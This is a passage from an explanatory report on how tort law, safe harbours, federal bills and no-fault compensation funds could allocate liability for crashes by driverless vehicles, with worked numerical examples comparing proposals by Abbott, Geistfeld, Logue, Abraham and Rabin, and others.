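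Human-driven cars are improving too. According to Waymo's summary of the research, automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. If every human-driven car had it, the human crash rate might fall by an eighth. In the earlier example, the average would drop from 4 injury crashes per million miles to 3.5, and the new fleet's advantage would shrink from 20 to 9 percent. But the fleet would benefit as well, because other cars would hit it less often. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and the Waymo car is rarely the one behind.

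The mix of human drivers can also change, which can make the comparison misleading. Suppose all the drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers in the example switched to driverless taxis. The remaining human drivers would have 3 injury crashes per million miles, and the taxis would have 3.2. The fleet would seem more dangerous than human drivers because it had replaced the worst of them, although the city would have far fewer crashes than before. A baseline from before the fleet arrived avoids this mistake but gradually goes out of date.

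The strictest baseline is the best autonomous fleet, which keeps getting safer. A new company might have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers have 3.77 and Waymo has 0.67. Each million miles its cars drive would prevent about 1.8 injury crashes if Waymo has too few taxis and the riders would otherwise drive themselves, but would add about 1.3 if they would otherwise take a Waymo.

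## Judging the software by a standard of care

A company can have the best safety record in a city and still lose a lawsuit over one crash, because the law on design defects compares its software with slightly better software. Several legal scholars would instead make a company whose software is safe enough pay only when the software drives badly or falls below a set standard. They disagree about how safe the software must be and who should bear the losses from the remaining crashes.

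### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) compared three crane accidents. In the first, a crane operator lowers a steel frame in the wrong place and hits a passer-by. In the second, a crane tips over although its operator did nothing wrong. In the third, a computer running an unmanned crane lowers a frame in the wrong place. American courts would judge the first accident under negligence law and treat the other two as product defects. Abbott thought the computer's mistake was more like the operator's than like the tipping crane, because the computer had taken over a person's job and failed at it in the same way.

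Abbott argued that this difference discourages businesses from using machines. If a computer and a human driver cost the same to employ, a firm that expects stricter liability for the computer will prefer the human, even when the computer is safer. Under Abbott's proposal, the supplier of a driving system could take the system's driving mistakes out of product liability by proving that the system is probably safer, on average, than a person. The court would then ask whether a reasonable person would have driven as the software did, and would ignore how the engineers designed it. If the driving was careless, the manufacturer and other suppliers would pay, since a computer has no money. Product liability would still cover the brakes, the engine and everything else that doesn't do a human driver's job.

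This protection depends only on the system's average safety. Suppose a system is ten times safer than a person overall but half as safe as a person in the rain. Abbott would still apply negligence to a crash in the rain, but he expected the company to lose many of those cases because a careful person would have avoided the crash.

A company could also lose the protection. If it had predicted one death per 200 million miles but the claimant's lawyers showed that the true figure was one per 50 million, worse than the human average of about one per 74 million, strict product liability would apply again. Abbott considered letting a company keep the protection as long as it honestly believed its cars were safe, but rejected this softer test because companies would then have less reason to monitor their cars closely.

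Abbott recognised that negligence gives manufacturers a weaker incentive to improve their products, but argued that replacing human drivers matters more. In Abbott's example, two vehicles each travel 10 billion miles, and a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles.

| Who drives the two vehicles | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| A person, and a computer ten times safer | 110 |
| A person, and a computer 100 times safer | 101 |
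| Two computers, each ten times safer than a person | 20 |

In Abbott's example, improving one computer driver saves 9 lives and replacing one human driver with a computer saves 90, so updating ten computer-driven vehicles saves as many lives as replacing one human driver. A software update can improve every vehicle in a fleet at once. The argument for weaker liability is therefore strongest while fleets are small and weakens as they grow.

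Abbott's premise that machines face stricter liability is also only partly right. A claimant still has to prove a defect, and in the death cases Smith collected, claimants lost more often in product liability than in negligence. Like Epstein's proposal, Abbott's rule would make small claims cheaper to bring, so the company might pay for more of the minor crashes its taxis cause, but it would pay for fewer of the crashes that only better-than-human driving could have prevented. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

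### Other ways to set the standard

Koopman and Widen propose that the law treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove carelessly, the manufacturer would pay. Their rule is similar to Abbott's, but it would apply whether or not the manufacturer had a good safety record, and the manufacturer could not use that record as a defence. The negligence claim would also exist alongside product liability instead of replacing it. Their rule therefore makes it easier for victims to sue, while Abbott's mainly rewards safe companies.

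Mark Geistfeld, in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), proposed settling most arguments about design before the cars go on sale. The same software drives every car of a given model, so testing can show how the design performs. A manufacturer would meet its duty by testing the system enough to show that it is sufficiently safer than human-driven cars, and by telling buyers about the remaining risk. The insurance premium would be a convenient way to do this because it sums up the risk in one number. If a properly working car then crashed, its design would not count as defective. The manufacturer would still pay if the software malfunctioned, for example if a bug made it freeze.

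The required safety margin strongly affects which companies benefit. Suppose a regulator required a crash rate no more than half that of human drivers. Waymo would pass easily on its published record. A fleet that crashed 30 percent less often than human drivers would fail and face ordinary design claims, even though it too would prevent injuries. A smaller margin would protect that fleet but leave less room for errors in the tests.

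In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) proposed a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. If only the operator or only the victim was careless, that person bears the loss. If both were careless, ordinary negligence rules apply. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if its product had no defect. The rule reflects their view that care and carelessness are human qualities. A robot only carries out its algorithm, so the way to prevent its mistakes is to make the manufacturer invest in a better algorithm.

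Guerra and colleagues assumed that a person has some control over the robot, for example by maintaining it or responding to its warnings, and excluded fully autonomous robots. Their rule can still apply to a driverless taxi if the fleet company is treated as the operator, with duties such as cleaning the sensors and keeping the cars off flooded roads. A company that both builds the system and runs the fleet pays whether or not its staff were careless.

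### One crash under each rule

Suppose a driverless taxi turns left across Ben's path and causes him $200,000 in losses. Ben was driving carefully. The taxi's sensors were clean, its software worked as its engineers intended, and the fleet has passed every safety test the rule requires.

In one version of the crash, a careful person would have seen Ben and waited. In the other, low sun would have hidden Ben's car from any human driver, but the taxi's radar detected it, and better software would have used that information and waited.

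| Rule | Who bears the loss if a careful person would have waited | Who bears it if only better software would have waited | What Ben has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability for design defects | Company | Company | A reasonable redesign would have prevented the crash |
| Abbott | Company | Ben | The taxi drove worse than a reasonable person |
| Koopman and Widen | Company | Company, but only through a product claim | Careless driving or a defect |
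| Geistfeld | Ben | Ben | A malfunction, or inadequate testing or disclosure |
| Guerra and colleagues | Company | Company | The software's decision caused the crash |

The table assumes that Ben can prove his case. Under today's law he might be unable to afford the experts, and would then bear the loss himself in both versions. Geistfeld's rule is the hardest on him because it judges the design as a whole. A taxi's design can be non-defective even if the taxi makes a mistake no sober driver would make, as long as such mistakes are rare.

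The results change if Ben was going a little too fast. Under Guerra and colleagues' residual rule, a victim who was the only careless person bears the entire loss, so Ben would get nothing. Strict liability with comparative fault would give him $160,000 if the jury put a fifth of the blame on him. The residual rule gives people a strong reason to be careful around robots, but the penalty for a small mistake can be very large.

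### What the company gains by becoming safer still

A rule that compares software with a person gives the company no financial reason to make the software safer than that person. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year, each causing $200,000 of harm, and a careful person would have avoided 30 of them. Under Abbott's rule, an update that prevents 10 of those 30 saves the company $2 million in damages. An update that makes better use of radar might prevent 20 of the other 70 crashes and $4 million of harm, but it would save the company nothing. The company would have too little incentive to develop abilities that people lack, even though those abilities are one of the main reasons to want software to drive.

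Geistfeld's rule has a similar problem once a system has passed its tests. Buyers may still prefer a car with a lower insurance premium, but premiums reflect only the crashes that insurance pays for.

The residual rule avoids this problem, and a simplified version of Guerra and colleagues' model shows how. If the manufacturer spends *r* on research, the expected harm is *K*/*r*, where *K* depends on how much people use the robots and how careful they are. The total cost to society is

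*r* + *K*/*r*,

which is lowest when *r* equals the square root of *K*. The figures below set *K* at 100.

| Research ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |

If everyone else is careful, a manufacturer under the residual rule pays for both the research and the harm, so it spends $10 million on research. If a legal standard instead requires only the safety that $5 million of research can buy, the manufacturer will spend only $5 million. Another $5 million would prevent $10 million of harm, but someone else bears that harm.

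A standard set at the $10 million level would work as well as residual liability, but whoever wrote it would need to know how much safety each dollar of research buys. Under residual liability, the manufacturer can use its own knowledge and nobody has to set a standard.

But the manufacturer's costs are higher under the residual rule. In the example, it pays $20 million, compared with $10 million if it meets a perfectly set standard. Guerra and colleagues expected their rule to make safer robots cheaper and drive unsafe ones out of the market. That is plausible when robots compete only with one another, but driverless taxis also compete with human drivers, who do not pay for crashes in which nobody was careless. The rule could therefore lead to fewer driverless taxis.

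In reply to the objection about weak incentives, Abbott argued that companies would still have some reason to improve because they would pay for careless driving. If that was not enough, regulators could require more safety. Abbott also expected the standard of care to rise.

### When people have to drive as well as computers

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people against computers. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car going 40 miles an hour, and the driver hits the child. Today the driver may not be liable if a reasonable person could not have stopped. Under Abbott's standard, the driver would be liable if the claimant showed that the same model of car stops within about 100 feet when software drives it.

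This departs less from existing law than it appears to. Courts already refuse to excuse drivers for slow reflexes or poor eyesight, because their victims are hurt just as badly. Abbott's standard would treat every human driver the same way. It would not apply where automation was unavailable or far too expensive, as with a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million.

Abbott considered a simpler alternative, treating the decision to drive as the careless act. But a computer that is ten times safer than a person overall could still be worse on ice. Under this rule, someone who skidded on black ice would be liable for having driven at all, even if the computer would have crashed too. Comparing the person's driving with what the computer would have done avoids this result.

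Judging human drivers against computers would shift more of the cost of crashes to drivers and their insurers, which is the usual reason given for lowering the company's share. The shift might be small, because Ann's insurer would still pay no more than her policy limit, however strict the standard. Abbott expected insurance for human drivers to become prohibitively expensive compared with insurance for self-driving cars. For that to happen, lawmakers would probably also have to raise the minimum policy limits, so that premiums reflected more of the harm.

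Abbott would eventually judge software against other software. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, the court could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped. The standard could be the usual, the average or the safest technology, and Abbott did not choose among them.

A standard based on the usual technology gives the leading company little reason to improve, while one based on the safest technology gives rivals a reason to catch up but is hard on newcomers. If the strictest standard made a new fleet pay for all the harm it caused, the fleet could crash half as often as human drivers and still pay more for crashes than they do. Abbott thought liability would hardly affect adoption by the time such a standard applied, because computers would rarely crash. That may be true for the safest company but not for a company trying to compete with it.

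### Victims who recover nothing

Any rule that imposes no liability when software meets the standard of care leaves some injured people without compensation. Abbott acknowledged that claimants would find it harder to recover damages, but argued that most people would rather avoid an injury than have a better chance of compensation for one. They can also buy their own insurance.

The reply is convincing for a very safe fleet. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, and 60 of them get full compensation while 40 get none. A fleet that cut injuries by 82 percent would injure 18. Even if none of them got compensation, 18 people would go without it instead of 40.

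The argument is less convincing for a fleet that only just qualifies. Abbott requires a company to prove that its system is safer than a person, but not by how much. A fleet that was 30 percent safer would injure 70 people a year instead of 100. If it compensated a third of them, about 47 would get nothing, compared with 40 when people drove. A larger safety margin, like the one in the earlier example of a regulator who demands half the human crash rate, would reduce the number of uncompensated victims.

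The reply also leaves out who chooses the risk. A taxi passenger can weigh a cheaper fare against weaker rights, but a pedestrian has no such choice and doesn't benefit from the lower fare. Lawmakers could keep strict liability for harm to people outside the taxi and let passengers accept weaker rights, but in the cents-per-mile example this would leave most of the extra cost in place, because most of it came from harm to people outside.

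### What has to be proved, and who decides

Abbott's rule makes the crash itself easier to judge. Jurors know how people drive, and they can watch a recording of the taxi without reading its code. But the rule also raises the harder question of whether the system is safer than a person on average.

Answering that question requires statistics on the whole fleet. New companies need the protection most, but they would have the most trouble proving that they deserve it because they have driven few miles. Both sides would also have to hire statisticians, which wouldn't be worthwhile for either in a dispute over a dented door.

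Abbott thought trials were well suited to testing a manufacturer's safety claims, since the claimant's lawyers have a strong incentive to look for flaws in them. But if each jury decides for itself, two juries hearing cases a month apart could disagree about whether the same software is safer than people. The answer doesn't depend on the details of the crash, so it would be cheaper for a regulator to decide it once for each system and review the decision as new data arrive, leaving courts to judge only the driving.

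### Safe harbours and existing federal law

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a stated safety standard. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a safe harbour with a well-chosen standard did better than any fixed share of strict liability.

American law generally gives carmakers no such protection. Under the U.S. Code, meeting a federal vehicle standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", meaning judge-made rules such as negligence and most product liability. The provision, which dates from 1966, makes federal standards a minimum, so a jury can find that a careful manufacturer would have done more.

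Federal law can still override a lawsuit that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim over a lap-only seat belt because preserving the carmaker's choice of belt was not an important aim of the federal rule. To defeat a claim this way, a carmaker therefore has to show both that it met the federal standard and that giving carmakers a choice was an important aim of that standard.

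Some members of Congress want to reverse the general rule. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would change a few words of the provision so that meeting a standard "exempts" a company from liability for failing to exceed it. In August, members of both chambers introduced the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which has the same purpose. Suppose a federal standard requires a car to stop within 200 feet, and better brakes would have stopped it within 180. Today an injured person can argue that leaving out the better brakes was a defect, but that claim would fail under these proposals.

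Two other amendments offered in May propose narrower safe harbours. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026) would bar punitive damages, but not compensation, when a vehicle met certain federal standards. This rule would have reduced the *Benavides* verdict from $243 million to $43 million if it had covered Tesla's system. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Bresnahan of Pennsylvania* (2026) would remove any duty to retrofit a vehicle with equipment that federal standards did not require when the vehicle was new. If courts treated software as equipment, this could weaken one of the strongest claims against a driverless fleet, which is that the company could have fixed a known fault with an update and did not.

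### The argument in Congress

Supporters of the August bill are mainly concerned with trucks. Mike Flood, who introduced it in the House, and its other sponsors said in *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026) that companies that met standards should not face expensive lawsuits for failing to exceed them. Supporters include the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, and several insurance groups.

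The industry's best argument is that regulators are more competent than juries to set standards. According to the American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026), NHTSA considers engineering data, costs and public comments before it adopts a standard, while a jury judges with hindsight, often years after the company made the vehicle. Different juries can also demand different designs, although a manufacturer has to sell the same vehicle in every state. The point about hindsight resembles Marchant and Lindor's complaint that an expert can nearly always think of a better design after a crash.

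Supporters of autonomous vehicles also blame the lawyers who bring crash lawsuits. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to the adoption of safer cars. Lawyers who take a share of each award have a financial interest in the outcome, but so do the companies asking for protection. Regulators, rather than trial lawyers, imposed the biggest recent setbacks for driverless fleets, such as Cruise's loss of its permits and California's freeway ban on Waymo.

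Plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups object that these laws would protect companies at the expense of the people they injure. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, has focused on a related provision that would protect ride-hailing apps such as Uber from liability for their human drivers' crimes and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trial Lawyers Vow to Fight Uber-Backed Amendment to Highway Bill* (2026), the association's chief executive, Linda Lipsen, called the highway bill containing that provision an "unprecedented attempt to give immunity" to companies responsible for deaths and serious injuries. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, described some of the proposals before another House committee in January as "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local laws protecting road users.

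The opponents' strongest argument is that federal standards are often late. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that NHTSA adopted a rule on seat belt reminders in early 2025, then postponed it until September 2028 after manufacturers objected. Under a safe harbour, a carmaker could probably leave out the new reminders until then without risking a lawsuit over them. Driving software changes much faster than seat belts, so a standard for it could go out of date within months. The loss of lawsuits would matter less if manufacturers respond mainly to regulators and publicity, as John Graham found.

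### A federal framework that keeps lawsuits

The main bill on autonomous vehicles, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would override some state regulation without protecting companies from lawsuits. Representative Bob Latta introduced it in February. It would require each manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The system would have to be able to obey traffic laws, respond to pedestrians and cyclists, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A state could not ban the sale of a vehicle with a safety case that met these requirements, but could still set its own traffic laws and insurance requirements.

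As introduced, the bill says that compliance with its main requirements does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. A safety case would also be a poor basis for Abbott's rule, since the manufacturer writes it and does not have to show that its system is safer than a human driver. The bill's reporting requirements would be more useful for applying the rule. Manufacturers would have to report their mileage every quarter, as well as their serious crashes, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, though the duty to report mileage would end after five years.

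A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes a party-line vote in which Democrats objected to overriding the states. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it but still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. An industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for the bill, and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

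The industry publicly defends this bill mostly as a way to replace different state rules with one federal framework. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, testimony to the Senate that month on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, Farrah (2026) asked Congress to include such a framework in the year's surface transportation bill. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) and other groups had already written to the subcommittee in January, objecting that an earlier draft disregarded consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice.

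Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further in Congress. On 22 May the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, which Holland & Knight (2026) say includes the first federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard, and juries would still decide liability. However, the American Trucking Associations say the bill also contains language on exceeding federal standards similar to that in the August proposal. If so, juries' freedom to judge a truck's design may depend on how courts interpret that language. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

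### Tests for how software drives

A safe harbour for driving software would need a federal standard for driving, and the United States does not have one yet. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that people can never drive, while keeping the same limits on stopping distance. Inside Global Tech notes that the proposal does not address whether the software brakes at the right time, which NHTSA treats as a separate question.

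NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary safety programme proposed by the Biden administration. Companies had suggested that few would take part, and safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak. The agency now plans compulsory rules instead. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that it would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and write tests to measure them. He said the tests should let a manufacturer know with certainty whether its vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

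This certainty would make the tests easy to use in court, but it could also make it easy for a car to pass without driving well. If a test measures how a car responds when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, engineers can tune the software for that situation. Cars on real streets face many others, such as having a pedestrian underneath, as the Cruise taxi did. NHTSA could reduce the problem by keeping some test scenarios secret, though manufacturers would then know less about whether their cars comply.

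The driving tests could also change the effect of the August bill. If the bill became law now, it would give a driverless taxi company little help in a case about a bad left turn, because no federal standard covers left turns. In a case like *Benavides*, Tesla might argue that it had no duty to add features that federal standards did not require, and the victims would reply that no relevant standard existed. Once NHTSA adopts driving tests, a company whose taxi had passed a left-turn test could argue that Ben's claim would hold it to a higher standard than the federal one and must fail. Courts might reject this argument, since the bill concerns how a company manufactures or equips a vehicle rather than how the vehicle drives. If they accepted it, a law written mainly for trucks would give driving software a safe harbour, and companies would not have to prove that their software was safer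 than a human driver.

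## Strict liability and no-fault funds that cover every car

Safe harbours and human standards of care narrow the liability gap between driverless fleets and human drivers by reducing what the fleets pay. Lawmakers could instead close the gap by making human drivers pay for as large a share of the harm from their crashes as the fleets do.

In the cents-per-mile example, human driving causes 20 cents of harm a mile and autonomous driving causes 10. If both sides have the same cost share, *s*, the autonomous vehicle's crash costs are lower by

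*s* × (20 − 10) cents a mile.

If both sides pay the same share of the harm, the safer car therefore always has the lower liability cost. The saving is 2.5 cents a mile if that share is a quarter, and it matches the full 10 cents of harm that switching prevents only if the share is 100 percent.

### Making carmakers pay for every crash

The legal scholar Kyle Logue proposed a rule of this kind, called enterprise liability, in a 2019 article for the Cato Institute. Anyone who suffered injury or property damage in a crash could claim compensation from the vehicle's manufacturer. They would have to prove only that the loss arose out of the vehicle's use. The rule would replace negligence claims against drivers, product liability claims over cars, and state no-fault schemes. It would cover every car sold after the law took effect, whether a person or software was driving.

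If Ann turned left across Ben's path in a new car, the car's manufacturer would pay Ben's medical bills and lost earnings. If a driverless taxi made the same turn, the taxi's manufacturer would pay. Manufacturers would add the expected cost to their prices, so they would add less to the price of a car that crashed less.

Based on federal crash data, the charge would be roughly $1,300 per vehicle a year, which is the $340 billion of economic costs in 2019 spread over about 260 million vehicles. That is a little high, because it includes costs such as traffic delays that victims could not claim. The owner of a car that halved crash harm would pay about $650 a year less than the owner of an ordinary car.

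Logue would probably limit compensation to economic losses. Few people buy insurance against pain and suffering, and leaving it out is a common political compromise in such schemes. But economic losses are only about a quarter of all crash harm, so in the cents-per-mile example the rule would give the safer car an advantage of about 2.5 cents a mile, although switching to that car prevents 10 cents of harm a mile.

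A bigger gap is that the rule would not apply to cars sold before it took effect. Americans buy about 17.5 million new cars a year, so replacing the whole stock takes about 15 years. During that time, the full charge would apply to a new driverless taxi but not to the old car it might replace. Higher prices for new cars would also encourage people to keep old ones, much as strict liability seems to have kept pilots flying old planes. Logue left open whether to phase older cars into the scheme, and suggested that higher minimum insurance limits could help with the transition.

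Logue's later article, *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), argues for enterprise liability for physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, including autonomous vehicles. One reason is that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using riskier products, so consumers have little financial incentive to choose safer ones. That reasoning applies equally to human-driven cars, and Logue says the framework is not specific to AI. But if Congress passed a statute that covered only AI, driverless fleets would pay for every injury while human drivers paid only for negligence, an imbalance the 2019 proposal avoids.

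### A model with strict liability on both sides

Dawid and Muehlheusser's model changed only what the autonomous car's company pays. In *Car accidents in the age of robots* (2021), De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues also changed the liability rule for human drivers.

In their model, one company sells autonomous cars, and competing firms sell conventional cars at cost. People differ in how much of a burden they find careful driving. All the harm falls on people outside the cars, who can do nothing to prevent a crash, and whoever is liable pays in full. An autonomous car benefits its buyer only by taking over the work of driving carefully and the liability for crashes. The company decides how much care to take after the sale, for example by updating the software. Before that, it can pay for research that makes care cheaper.

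Let *x* be how carefully a person drives, *c* the cost of each unit of care, *p* the chance of a crash at that level of care, and *H* the harm a crash causes. Under strict liability, the most that person would pay for an autonomous car is

*c* × *x* + *p* × *H*.

Under negligence, a careful driver owes no damages, so the most they would pay is *c* × *x*.

Suppose careful driving costs a person $300 a year in time and effort and still leaves $500 of expected harm. The company's care costs $200 per car and leaves $200 of expected harm. If this person switches to the company's autonomous car, the total falls from $800 to $400, so society gains $400.

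| Rule for human drivers | Rule for the company | Most the buyer would pay | Cost to the company | Company's margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| Negligence | Negligence | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $300 | $400 | −$100 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $800 | $200 | $600 |

The company's margin matches society's gain only when both the company and human drivers face strict liability. If the company faces strict liability and human drivers face negligence, the company can't sell the car at a profit, even though the car halves the total cost. Critics of full liability for autonomous vehicles worry about this combination. If the company faces negligence and human drivers face strict liability, too many people are encouraged to switch. The company would still make $600 if its car caused $700 of harm,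 although the total cost would be $900, more than when a person drives.

Strict liability also gives the company a better reason to do research. If research cut the remaining harm from $200 to $100, the company would save $100 per car under strict liability and nothing under negligence. De Chiara and colleagues proved that negligence always leads to too little research in their model. Strict liability on both sides leads to the right amount, except sometimes when the improved car would also appeal to people who find careful driving easy. To sell to them, the company has to lower its price for everyone, which can make the research unprofitable.

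The result changes if victims can also help prevent crashes, because strict liability gives them less reason to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues therefore recommended strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it is mature. Abbott instead wanted the standard to get stricter over time. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Abbott would at first leave human drivers under ordinary negligence, and the worst combination in the table is strict liability for the company alone.

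The most important assumption is that everyone pays in full. If human drivers paid only a fifth of the damages they owed, the person in the example would pay at most $400 for the autonomous car, and the company would only break even. Logue's rule avoids this problem because it makes a carmaker liable instead of a driver with a small insurance policy.

In the model, people also travel too much in autonomous cars because the manufacturer pays for the crashes. De Chiara and colleagues would correct this by making the user pay the state after each crash. Taxi companies can include the cost of crashes in a fare per mile, so the problem mainly concerns cars that people own.

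### A fund that replaces lawsuits

In the early twentieth century, American states introduced workers' compensation, under which employers paid for workplace injuries regardless of fault and workers gave up most of their rights to sue them. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) proposed Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, a similar exchange for autonomous vehicles.

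Manufacturers would pay into a federal fund, and the fund would compensate anyone injured by the operation of an autonomous vehicle, including passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody would have to prove a defect. The fund would pay:

- all medical costs, apart from small charges to the patient
- up to $1 million for lost wages
- up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from a lasting injury
- up to $1 million to the family of someone killed.

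Buyers could pay for higher limits. The fund would not cover property damage, because most people already insure their cars and homes. It could also refuse a claim if the owner's negligence, such as not installing a software update, caused the injury.

Injured people could no longer sue the manufacturer or its suppliers for compensation, even if the brakes had failed. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct, where state law allowed them, and could sue outsiders such as hackers or vandals. The vehicle's insurer would pass claims to the fund, and an administrative judge would settle disputes.

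This would greatly reduce legal costs. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which people who sued over car crashes kept only 52 percent of the money spent on their cases. Another RAND study estimated that a pure no-fault system would spend about 7 percent on legal costs. Small claims would also become worth bringing, as under Epstein's proposal.

Abraham and Rabin thought Geistfeld's safety test would be too easy to pass. A chainsaw guard can be defective even if it makes the saw twice as safe as one with no guard, and they saw no reason to judge autonomous vehicles differently. Under their fund, no one would need to choose a safety standard.

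But the payment limits weaken the incentive to prevent deaths. Smith put the cost of a death at about $9 million, so a $1 million payment would cover about a ninth of it. The manufacturer would pay nearly the whole cost of a broken leg, so relative to the harm, it would save more by preventing broken legs than by preventing deaths.

### When the fund would start

The fund would begin when autonomous vehicles made up 25 percent of all registered vehicles, or about 65 million. Existing law would apply until then. Even if half of all new cars were autonomous, reaching that number would take more than seven years. The proposal therefore does little for the early period, when high liability could most easily delay a launch.

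Registrations are also a poor measure of how common autonomous vehicles are on the road. If each one travelled three times as far as an ordinary car, because most were taxis, they would account for half of all driving once they made up a quarter of registrations. A threshold based on miles would start the fund sooner.

The fund would cover only autonomous vehicles, so its effect on the choice between autonomous and human-driven cars depends on how it treats crashes between the two. Abraham and Rabin considered letting people hurt in the human-driven cars sue as they do now, letting them claim from the fund, or requiring them to carry their own insurance. In a shorter version of the proposal, Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), they preferred either the fund or compulsory insurance to lawsuits. They also wanted to stop people in autonomous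 vehicles from suing careless human drivers.

If people in human-driven cars could claim from the fund, manufacturers of autonomous vehicles would pay more for crashes, and human drivers and their insurers would pay less. Suppose a careless human driver hits a driverless taxi, injuring himself and the taxi's passenger. Today his insurer owes the passenger compensation, and he may get nothing. Under the fund, the taxi's manufacturer could pay both of them. Abraham and Rabin would exclude some extremely negligent drivers. They also suggested a temporary tax credit for buyers of autonomous vehicles. Compulsory insurance would treat autonomous and human-driven vehicles more equally, because people in human-driven cars would pay for their own cover.

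Abraham and Rabin thought the cost would hardly deter companies from deploying autonomous vehicles, since the vehicles promise large profits and payments to a fund are more predictable than jury awards. Their point about predictability is reasonable, but they had no data on how many vehicles companies would deploy at different costs.

### Which vehicle's crash is it?

Without fault, the law still needs a way to decide which vehicle a crash should be attributed to. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Abraham and Rabin's article calls this question difficult because weather, other vehicles and road networks can also contribute to a crash. Logue's outline does not specify how two manufacturers should divide the costs when their cars collide.

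The answer affects how much a safer fleet saves. In an earlier example, a human-driven fleet was in 100 equally harmful crashes and started 50 of them. The autonomous fleet that replaced it was in 40, of which it started 5. If every manufacturer paid for crashes regardless of fault, the two fleets' bills would be:

| Who pays when two vehicles collide | Human-driven fleet | Autonomous fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
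| The manufacturer of the vehicle that started the crash | 50 crashes | 5 crashes |
| Both manufacturers, half each | 50 crashes | 20 crashes |

Splitting the cost of every crash equally seems unfair to a company whose taxi was hit while stopped at a red light, and it reduces the saving from switching to the autonomous fleet. But it also saves the company half the cost of a crash whenever its software prevents one that someone else's mistake would have caused. The company would not get that saving if only the vehicle that started the crash had to pay.

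### Pearl's compensation fund

In *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2018), Pearl proposed a fund modelled on the federal vaccine fund. It would cover injuries and deaths caused by autonomous vehicles, but not property damage. NHTSA would run the fund and finance it with a tax of less than $1,000 on each autonomous vehicle sold, split equally between the buyer and the seller.

An injured person would have to apply to the fund before suing, and could then either accept its offer and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. People with strong cases and large losses would be the most likely to reject the offer, so manufacturers would still face some of the verdicts they fear most.

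Pearl's rough estimate of the tax contains one error that makes it too low and another that makes it too high. Pearl started from 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year and assumed that autonomous vehicles would prevent 94 percent of them. That leaves 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, but the calculation uses half of each. With the correct numbers, the fund would pay about $4 billion a year instead of $2 billion. If companies sold 2.5 million autonomous vehicles a year, the tax would be about $1,600 per vehicle instead of $800. The estimate also assumes that every car on the road is autonomous. In the early years most cars would still have human drivers, so the fund would receive far fewer claims.

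A tax on each sale also doesn't depend on how far the vehicle travels. It would be the same for a taxi that drives 60,000 miles a year as for a family car that drives 12,000.

### Whether a company's own crashes affect its bill

A company has a financial reason to prevent crashes only if doing so reduces what it pays. Suppose ten companies have equal market shares, and one could spend $1 million on an update that prevents 15 injuries, each of which would cost $200,000 to compensate.

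| How companies pay | What the company saves | Does the $1 million update pay for itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company pays for its own crashes | $3 million | Yes |
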